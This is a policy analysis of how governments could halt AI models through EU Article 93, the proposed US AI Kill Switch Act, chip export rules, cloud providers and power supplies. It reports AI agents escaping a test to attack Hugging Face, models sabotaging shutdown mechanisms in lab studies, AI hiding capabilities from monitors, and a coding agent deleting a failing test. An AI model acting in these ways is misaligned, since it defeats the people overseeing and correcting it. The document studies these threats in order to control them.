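Since 10 August the Commission has also had a faster route. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows it to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning one that looks sound at first sight. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Commission created it in a regulation about procedure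 and Article 93 does not itself provide for emergency measures.

The requirement for a breach before a halt could also protect older models. The duties have applied since August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after 2 August that year (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but companies generally have until August 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance.

### What a withdrawal or recall would stop

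Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a company's free chatbot counts. Withdrawal means preventing further supply. Recall covers products that customers already have, which the company must aim to get back, take out of service or disable.

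The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and Article 93 applies the same words to models. Withdrawal and recall differ little for a hosted model, because customers can't use it once the developer stops answering their requests. They differ more when a business runs its own copy, because a recall would require the developer to try to have that copy disabled. Nobody could do this for every copy of a published model.

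All these measures apply to supply to the EU, wherever the computers are. A developer could keep running a withdrawn model in a Swedish data centre for customers in Brazil. It could probably comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI blocked Italians in 2023, though some Europeans would get around the block with VPNs. Training could continue everywhere, and so could most internal use, which the Act largely exempts.

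A large developer that withdrew from the EU would still lose all its business there at once, in a market of about 450 million people. The Commission's main leverage is that companies want to keep selling in Europe, so Article 93 would be much less effective against a developer with no European customers.

### Enforcement since August

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than thirty companies under Article 91, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring another 38 people to monitor the companies.

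The Commission has also threatened to restrict or withdraw models. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, which is the first thing it would have to establish before withdrawing one.

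In October a senior commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's break-ins at three outside organisations. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

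Even if the official is right, withdrawal would not suit the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never put it on the market. The Commission could ask OpenAI to reduce the risk in some other way. It could also withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved in the attack, but customers would then lose access because of what happened in OpenAI's laboratory.

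### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced its part in that attack on 21 July.

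That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a company that meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one
- it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

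The first condition is easy for a frontier developer to meet. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour used earlier, a developer with 100,000 chips would spend $100 million in:

$100 million ÷ (100,000 × $2.50) = 400 hours, or about 17 days

The other two conditions leave gaps. A start-up could spend billions on a model and escape the law because it had not sold anything yet. A large developer could argue that it was not offering a model to others if only its own staff used it. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, and could use those updates to close the gaps.

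Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to carry out four measures, and the Secretary could order any of them in an emergency:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The order would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, and it could include other steps. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention training. An order to stop all inference would still interrupt reinforcement learning, because a model must run to attempt its practice tasks. It would not stop the initial training of the company's next model.

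Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds don't require physical or financial harm. They occur when the AI interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

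The last of these, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario, is extremely broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary could hardly shut down a model over that under the proportionality rule, but the definition itself would do little to restrain a Secretary who wanted an excuse for a shutdown.

In other respects the trigger is too narrow. It excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass the test. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, because the attack is the best-known example of what the bill is meant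 to stop.

The bill would not have authorised the June order against Fable 5 either, because the Secretary would have had to wait for an incident. Amazon's researchers had found a way for people to misuse the model, but it hadn't resisted its operators or caused any known harm.

A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Unlike the FTC's deletion orders, this keeps the evidence and lets the company restore the model if the government made a mistake. The company must also warn users and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review, which is a much stronger check than the sworn statements the FTC accepted.

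Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June averaged about $74 million a day, so the penalty would equal a little over a quarter of that. After 40 days, the penalties would add up to the maximum European fine calculated above.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. But the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for lifting it, even for a company that has fixed the problem.

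Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress. That leaves only a few weeks, because the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

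### Two proposals for California

California's legislature passed its own shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown covered training, the finished model and any modified versions, provided the developer controlled them. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

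SB 1047 would have required companies to have an off switch, but it gave no official the power to order its use. The attorney general would have had to go to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

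Newsom returned to the question in September 2026, when he set up a working group to suggest stronger AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer, a letter dated 15 October. Under Anthropic's plan, independent evaluators would alert the state's attorney general to the risks they found. If one of those risks could soon lead to a catastrophe, the attorney general could seek a court order pausing the model. The judge could forbid the company to release the model, use it internally or develop it further.

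Anthropic's proposal covers more of a model's life cycle than Article 93 or the Kill Switch Act, and it would allow a halt before anything had gone wrong. It would also give California a clearer case than Florida has against OpenAI, because a judge could apply a test written for AI instead of extending nuisance law to cover a training run. Its weakness is that it depends on the evaluators. Anthropic wants outside auditors to work inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund to which the companies contribute. Without such auditors, the attorney general might have no evidence to show a judge.

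Anthropic also agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but warned that a law limited to shutdowns could create a false sense of security. It favoured narrower tools as well, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer. In its own letter five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block risky models. A developer has an interest in avoiding such orders, although Anthropic would be subject to them too.

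### The risk of a wrongful order

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that the government needs to know in advance who can stop a dangerous model. Rep. Ted Lieu wants federal officials to have "clear authority and process", according to a news report on his office's website. The events of June support his case, because officials who wanted Fable 5 offline had to use an export law that may not cover hosted models. A statute with a defined trigger and a route to court would have been better for both sides.

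TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), published within days of the bill's introduction, raised the concern that businesses could lose a model they depend on. The bill partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of asking for gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. But the Secretary only has to consider these things, and a company could receive an emergency order before finding out whether its fallback works.

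FindLaw asks how anyone would know that an AI was hiding its abilities if it were good at hiding them. This difficulty affects innocent companies too, because an accusation of concealment is hard to prove and almost as hard to disprove, so it would be a convenient pretext.

The president appoints the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would decide whether an incident had occurred and would also hear the company's first appeal. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for criticising the president could find a technical breach and order a shutdown, and the company would lose customers until a court acted. The bill has some protections, including court review and a report to Congress on the reasons for the order. But it does not require an independent technical finding, and freedom of information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit. The suspicion that the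 government treated Anthropic unfairly in June would be just as hard to settle under this bill.

A time limit like the one on the Environmental Protection Agency's emergency orders would improve the bill. An AI order could expire after a week or two unless a judge extended it, so officials could act quickly without controlling a company indefinitely. The bill should also prevent officials from using export controls to get around its limits, since it currently leaves their other powers unchanged.

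Requiring a judge's approval from the start, as Anthropic proposes, makes political abuse harder, but it could delay a halt if the state's evidence is weak or the judge wants to hear from the company. In Europe the more likely political problem is that the Commission won't act. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, and withdrawing a leading American model would be a very visible provocation.

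People may try to stop a model without having the authority to do so. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A switch that can turn off a model for hundreds of millions of people would be an attractive target for a hostile government, so the developer must be able to check that an order is genuine.

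### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

*The Law of Stop*, Perez's 2026 study, provides the best evidence on what stops AI systems in practice. It counts seven binding stop requirements among forty instruments, which makes such requirements look rarer in law than they are. Twelve of the forty are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which have no legal force, and another thirteen are state laws on companion chatbots. All seven binding requirements are among the remaining fifteen.

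The content of the seven supports Perez's complaint better than their number does. Only three provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The EU AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems, but leaves its use to the businesses using those systems and gives no public authority the right to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Vietnamese authorities can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

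Perez also studied 1,480 actual incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 that he had used to develop his method, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system.

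The two models chose the same answer in 91% of cases when deciding whether AI was central to the harm, 80% when identifying what had stopped the system, and 60% when judging whether a stop would have been feasible. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because "no stop" was the right answer so often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

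For the question of what had stopped the system, kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement:

(0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46

By the usual rule of thumb, that is moderate agreement. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32, so Perez's claims about what could have stopped a system are less reliable than his count of what did stop one. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had registered in advance, but he registered them after both models had finished and he had looked at the disagreements in 200 cases. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

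The 80% figure includes cases that no halt order could have stopped in time, so it is not the failure rate of attempts to halt AI. Perez counted a case as a stop only if someone interrupted the harm or the system's use. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 therefore counts as "no stop", even though it was over in a moment. The database also contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, and is less likely to include harms that someone quietly prevented.

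The 241 cases in which something did stop the system are more useful for judging the new laws. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 of them, agencies gave orders in 58 and courts in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. Automatic technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32. This suggests that deciding who may give an order, and on what evidence, matters at least as much as building a kill switch.

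Someone or something stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving agents and other highly autonomous systems, compared with 18% for the least autonomous ones. Most of the highly autonomous systems were vehicles and robots, though, and the models often rated the same system's autonomy differently. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting an attempt to stop it, so the study provides little evidence of how today's software agents would respond to such an attempt.

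### Six places to interrupt an agent

Laboratory experiments give more reason to worry about resistance. Perez cites a study with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a different benchmark built from ordinary situations, the rate was about 16%. All these models are old, and some may have suspected they were being tested. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on telling a model to accept shutdown.

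A model can act only through the program that carries out its requests. People can stop that program by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model outputs. Perez therefore argues for controls that the agent cannot alter. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to have the technical ability to stop its system, but it does not require the company to keep the system from interfering with that ability.

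Suppose a company in Lyon uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on a server the company rents, calls a model hosted by an American developer, and has the passwords for the company's bank and email accounts. The table applies both laws to the six places where Perez thinks someone could interrupt such an agent.

| Place | Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer must stop supplying it in the EU | The developer must stop inference or suspend the company's account |
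| Connections to tools | Not covered | Covered only if the developer runs them |
| The program's server | Not covered | Not covered, unless a covered company operates the agent |
| The model's servers | Can keep running for customers outside the EU | Must stop running the model if the order ends all inference |
| The chips | Not covered | No order to a separate chip owner, but rules could require the developer to be able to cut the model's computing power |
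| The power supply | Not covered | Not covered |

Both laws work mainly through the developer, so they are most effective at stopping the model itself and weak almost everywhere else. That may not stop the agent in Lyon, because many businesses set up their programs to switch to another supplier when a model stops responding. The agent could keep paying bills with a different model a few seconds later. To stop it reliably, someone would have to act at the company's server or cancel the passwords, and neither law gives an authority a direct way to make the company do that.

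The Kill Switch Act might apply to some cloud providers. It covers companies that "operate" a sufficiently expensive system, whether or not they developed it, so a cloud provider that sold access to its own copy and earned enough from it could receive a separate order. Article 93, by contrast, is addressed to the model's provider, which would have to get its resellers to cooperate.

None of these interruptions can reverse what the agent has already done. Once the program has sent a payment, the bank has a record of it and doesn't check whether the model is still running. An email stays in the recipient's inbox. If the agent copied a password to another machine, someone has to find the copy and change the password.

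An abrupt stop can also create problems. For example, the agent might have 200 invoices to pay and update the company's accounts after every ten payments. If the halt comes after payment 127, the accounts show only 120, and anyone who restarts the agent from those accounts will pay seven invoices twice. A safer stop, which neither law requires, would let the agent finish recording what it had done but prevent it from starting anything new.

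Repairing the damage is a separate job for the bank, the suppliers and the company's own staff, who would need to know exactly what the agent did. The Kill Switch Act would make the developer preserve its records, but those mostly show the instructions the model sent to the program. The best evidence of which payments went through would be in the logs of the company in Lyon and its bank, and the bill would not require either of them to keep them.

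## Reaching a developer through its cloud, chip and power suppliers

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is meant to slow Chinese AI developers, but it binds the companies that sell, own and run the chips those developers rent, not the developers themselves. A regulator could try the same approach on an American developer by ordering its cloud provider to close its account or its electricity supplier to disconnect it. The order's effect would depend mainly on whether the developer had other suppliers.

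### The November chip rule

The United States has required licences to ship its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that using a computer remotely was not an export. A new BIS rule narrows that exception without abolishing it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

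Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. BIS decides applications case by case.

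Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speed assumed earlier for Florida's case, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the point at which California's frontier AI law applies. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but not enough to train a frontier model. A provider can't avoid the rental rule's threshold by splitting work between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share their workload over a network.

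The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks and a year later rents 2,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The data centre then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS had been more lenient in May, when it told "bona fide" data centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they had already installed, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

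The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

A Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre appears to fall outside the new requirement, because selling chips to that data centre is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

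BIS also used the rule, which tightened US control of chips, to remove the Biden-era export control category for model weights. BIS had never enforced that category.

### Knowing the customer

Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Under the new rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. If a start-up in Singapore wants 3,000 chips, the provider has to find out whether the start-up's parent company is in Shenzhen. If the start-up resells computing time, the provider also has to ask who buys it.

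BIS has imposed similar checks before. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 opened a way to sell certain chips to China on conditions that included "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor, so a provider has to know what its customer is doing as well as who it is. Several Chinese internet companies run large recommender systems and also develop language models, often on the same kinds of chips. A provider that takes a customer's word could be renting out a cluster for training language models, but a provider that wants proof has to inspect the work more closely than many customers would allow.

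### Penalties and the expected effect

The ordinary penalties for breaking US export law apply. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and BIS can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. On a shipment of chips worth $100 million, the civil fine could reach $200 million.

BIS can't easily imprison a data centre manager in Johor, so its threat to cut off chip supplies probably matters more. Existing providers that miss the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions". Foreigners involved in evasion could go on the Entity List, which makes it very hard to buy controlled American goods, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These measures don't switch off chips that are already running, so a provider that has all the chips it wants might carry on for a while,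 though it would eventually need spare parts and newer chips.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security predicts that the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The restrictions are unlikely to stop that training altogether, because a developer such as Moonshot would still have chips in China, its existing weights and its researchers. Even a complete cut-off from overseas data centres would probably delay its next model rather than prevent it.

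### The Remote Access Security Act

The House took a more direct approach in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a restricted item over a network, wherever the item is. The department could then require a licence for renting a chip, even if the chip had not been exported or transferred. That would also close the gap for data centres in the United States.

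The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill by early December, and like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if it isn't law by 3 January 2027. The November rule does part of what the bill would do, but its legal basis is weaker. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies as "contestable", and a provider that took BIS to court could point out that the House thought a new law was necessary.

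Neither measure would let an official cut off an American developer. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruptions to the infrastructure a model runs on, including servers, chips and electricity. No federal law provides such a power for AI. An injunction against a developer could bind a cloud provider that knowingly helped the developer violate it, but a court would first need a case against the developer.

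### What a cloud provider can do

Under an order, a cloud provider must first work out which accounts belong to the developer. A frontier developer's main accounts are easy to find because it has a contract worth billions of dollars and dedicated staff at the provider. Smaller accounts may belong to a subsidiary, a contractor or a reseller. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check such customers and be able to shut down the machines they used.

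Closing a developer's cloud account doesn't necessarily stop a training run. If the provider only cancels the developer's passwords, a run that has already started can continue without anyone logged in. The provider also has to end the jobs or turn off the machines. It should cancel the developer's chip reservations too, or the run could start again under another account.

A cluster has one network that joins its chips together and another that links it to the internet, and cutting them can have very different effects. Without the internet link, a hosted model can't answer customers and nobody can copy its weights out, but a training run can continue if its data is already on site. A large training run stops at once if the internal network is cut, because the chips can no longer share their results.

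A developer can copy a checkpoint elsewhere in minutes, so the provider should cut the internet link before telling the developer anything. It can then stop the jobs and preserve the disks. A halt order should mention preservation explicitly, because cloud providers normally delete a former customer's data some weeks or months after an account closes.

### What the provider can see

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and where they are, because it charges for them. It can also measure electricity, heat, storage and network traffic. If 50,000 tightly connected chips run at full power for two months, the customer is almost certainly training a large model.

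A cloud provider usually can't see a model's code, training data or weights, because developers often encrypt their files and hold the keys, and contracts limit what the provider's staff may look at. Reinforcement learning is also hard to tell apart from serving the model to users. The provider could therefore carry out an order to stop everything the developer runs, but to stop training and leave the chatbot on, it would need the developer to tell it which machines were used for training.

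Microsoft ran into these limits in 2025. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. People who knew what was in the files had told the journalists. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files. The records showed how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Based on this, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services in September. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently already moved the data elsewhere.

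### How Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy

Two months earlier, Microsoft had cut off a customer much faster. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company that runs one of the country's largest refineries and is about 49% owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's services without warning, and staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams.

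The EU had no direct power over the email of Nayara, an Indian company. Nayara argued that it had paid for its licences in full and that no American or Indian law required Microsoft to act. But Microsoft has a large business in Europe and apparently chose to upset one customer rather than risk breaking the sanctions. To avoid a penalty for doing too little, a supplier may do more than an order requires, since most of the resulting harm falls on its customer.

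Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft restore the service. Microsoft restored it by 30 July, after eight days and before the court had ruled, and Nayara dropped the case. The sanctions were still in force, so the cut-off ended because Microsoft had changed its mind about what they required.

Nayara's refinery kept running throughout, although the sanctions disrupted its shipping. Replacing an email service in a week is much easier than replacing 100,000 chips. A frontier developer that lost its main cloud provider would be disrupted far more than Nayara was, and it would have just as much reason to go to court.

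### Who owns the computing power

The table shows the main sources of computing power that leading developers have announced. It is not complete, and the companies don't publish how much of their work each supplier handles.

| Developer | Main sources of computing power | What an order to outside suppliers could reach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google | Most of it, if every supplier received the order |
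| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has planned sites of its own with Fluidstack | Most of it, if every supplier received the order |
| Google | Its own data centres, using chips it designs | Very little |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with some capacity from CoreWeave, Google and others | The rented part |
| SpaceX's AI division | Mostly its own data centres around Memphis | Very little |
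| Moonshot | Rents, including from data centres outside China | The part outside China |

An order to suppliers would affect Anthropic much more than Google. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all stopped serving Anthropic, it would lose its hosted models, its training runs and most internal use of its models within hours, whether or not it cooperated. Google is its own cloud provider, so an authority that wanted to stop its training would have to order Google itself to stop, and would then have the same problems of inspection and proof as with any other developer.

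A developer that owns its data centres still depends on others for new chips, electricity and network connections. Refusing it new chips has no immediate effect, because the chips it already has will work for years. The refusal mainly limits the size of later models. However, a regulator would need to order only a few companies to stop supplying chips, since Nvidia and a few others design most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them.

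Using several suppliers weakens an order that reaches only some of them. Take the earlier example of a run that needs 100,000 chips for 29 days, and suppose the developer rents them equally from four providers. If an order stops three of the four, 25,000 chips remain:

29 days × (100,000 ÷ 25,000) = 116 days

The run takes four times as long, and perhaps longer if the developer has to adapt its software to a different kind of chip. The developer would probably speed it up by taking chips from less urgent work. To stop the run, an authority would have to identify all the suppliers and serve them at the same time, before the developer could move a checkpoint from one to another.

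A foreign supplier may refuse to comply with an American order. If a Norwegian company rents chips to OpenAI, the order doesn't automatically bind it, and Norwegian law might require it to honour its contract. The United States could still threaten to cut off the company's supply of new chips, as it does with data centres in Asia under the November rule. That should work on a provider that needs Nvidia's next product, but one that uses Chinese chips has much less to lose.

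### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could be built to stop working automatically unless someone regularly renewed its license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this idea, known as offline licensing, in its plan for a global "pause button" on large training runs.

In a typical design, the chip generates a random number that it has never used before. The owner sends this number to a licensing authority, which adds an allowance, such as one day of computation, and signs the result with a secret cryptographic key to create a licence. The chip checks the signature, works until it has used up the allowance, and then stops until it receives another licence. The owner can't reuse an old licence because each one matches a fresh random number. The chip never needs an internet connection, since the owner can deliver the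 licence by any convenient means.

To halt the chips, the authority stops signing. The speed of the halt depends on how long each licence lasts. With monthly licences and evenly spread renewals, a chip would run for another 15 days on average. With daily licences, every chip would stop within a day. Daily renewal for 100,000 chips would be a light load for a computer:

100,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 signatures a second

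The owner has the chip, however, and may try to disable the check. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each chip. Each block checks the licence independently and can interfere with the chip's work if the licence isn't valid. An attacker who disabled a hundred blocks would still have a chip that didn't work properly. Petrie argues that manufacturers could build the blocks from standard circuit parts, but the paper describes a design, not a chip that anyone has built and tested against attack.

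Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of the technology needed for a halt. They gave their lowest rating to restrictions built into chips. Software on the chips got the same rating, partly because it may be easier to get around. They gave their highest rating to tracking shipments of new chips, inspecting data centres and imposing controls there.

The high grade for data centre controls is only partly convincing, because it covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Turning chips off is easy, but it is much harder to tell from external measurements whether they are being used for training or inference. In a later paper, Barnett writes that the tools for this still need to be developed beyond prototypes.

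Even a perfect licensing chip would take years to become useful, because it would have no effect on the millions of chips already in use. Most of the world's computing power would first have to come from the new design, and owners would have a good reason to keep their old chips running.

### Cutting the power

Texas already has a law for disconnecting large electricity users, but it is meant to protect the grid, not to regulate computing. SB 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, applies to customers that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after 31 December 2025. Their utilities must be able to cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders forced outages to prevent a wider collapse. Before forced outages become necessary, ERCOT can also tell customers with backup generators to switch to them or use less power.

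Assume that each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The law then covers a site with at least:

75,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = 50,000 chips

That would include most new sites built for frontier training, but it is more than 60 times the size of the smallest cluster the November chip rule covers. It may also miss the parts of OpenAI's Abilene data centre that were running before 2026.

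SB 6 shows that a grid operator can have the equipment and the legal right to disconnect a data centre at short notice. But the computers may keep running, because large data centres have backup batteries and generators, and some of the newest have their own gas turbines. An order to halt a model would have to cover those too, so someone would have to go to the site or persuade the data centre's operator to cooperate.

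Suddenly disconnecting data centres can also endanger the grid. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so if a large amount of demand disappears, voltage and frequency rise until the operator can reduce supply. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reported that data centres dropped 3 gigawatts of demand in seconds from PJM, the grid that serves Washington, DC and all or part of 13 states. This is more than twice the output of one nuclear reactor at Peach Bottom. In July 2024, a power line fault made dozens of data centres in Virginia switch to their backup systems, which removed about 1.5 gigawatts of demand.

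Savalia expects regulators to respond with mandatory "ride-through" rules, which would keep data centres connected during short disturbances. The rules would still allow a planned halt, but the operator would have to reduce the load in stages instead of opening a switch. Engineers can do that in minutes or hours, which is still quick compared with obtaining the order.

Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the grid as a last resort against an AI that has escaped human control and spread widely. They think stopping an AI confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward, but they are unsure that any method would work against one that had spread to personal computers. Cutting off a region's electricity would do enormous harm to the people who depend on it, and any copy of the AI in another region would survive.

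### Is this leverage shrinking?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI if they wait too long. At present most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, most of the chips are in the United States, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Barnett names several trends that could undo this advantage:

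- smuggling and ordinary sales put more chips in places that no government tracks
- developers learn to train one model across many small, distant clusters
- better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability
- someone trains or releases a dangerous model, which others can then run on a few chips

The third trend is the easiest to test with numbers. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips a month to train today. To fit into a month on 760 chips, just under the threshold of the November rule, it would need about 132 times less computation:

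100,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 132

That takes about four and a half years at a factor of 3 a year, or about 14 months at a factor of 60. The range is too wide to help a regulator much in choosing a date, but on either estimate a fixed threshold fairly soon fails to keep today's abilities out of reach.

As long as the most capable models need tens of thousands of chips close together, an authority can find where a company is training one. Leading developers use better methods to build more capable models rather than to use fewer chips, and they are still building larger data centres. Distributed training would remove the need to keep the chips close together, and Barnett notes that frontier companies continue to publish research on how to do it efficiently. So far it seems a greater threat to a future treaty than to an order against Anthropic or OpenAI, whose main suppliers are well known.

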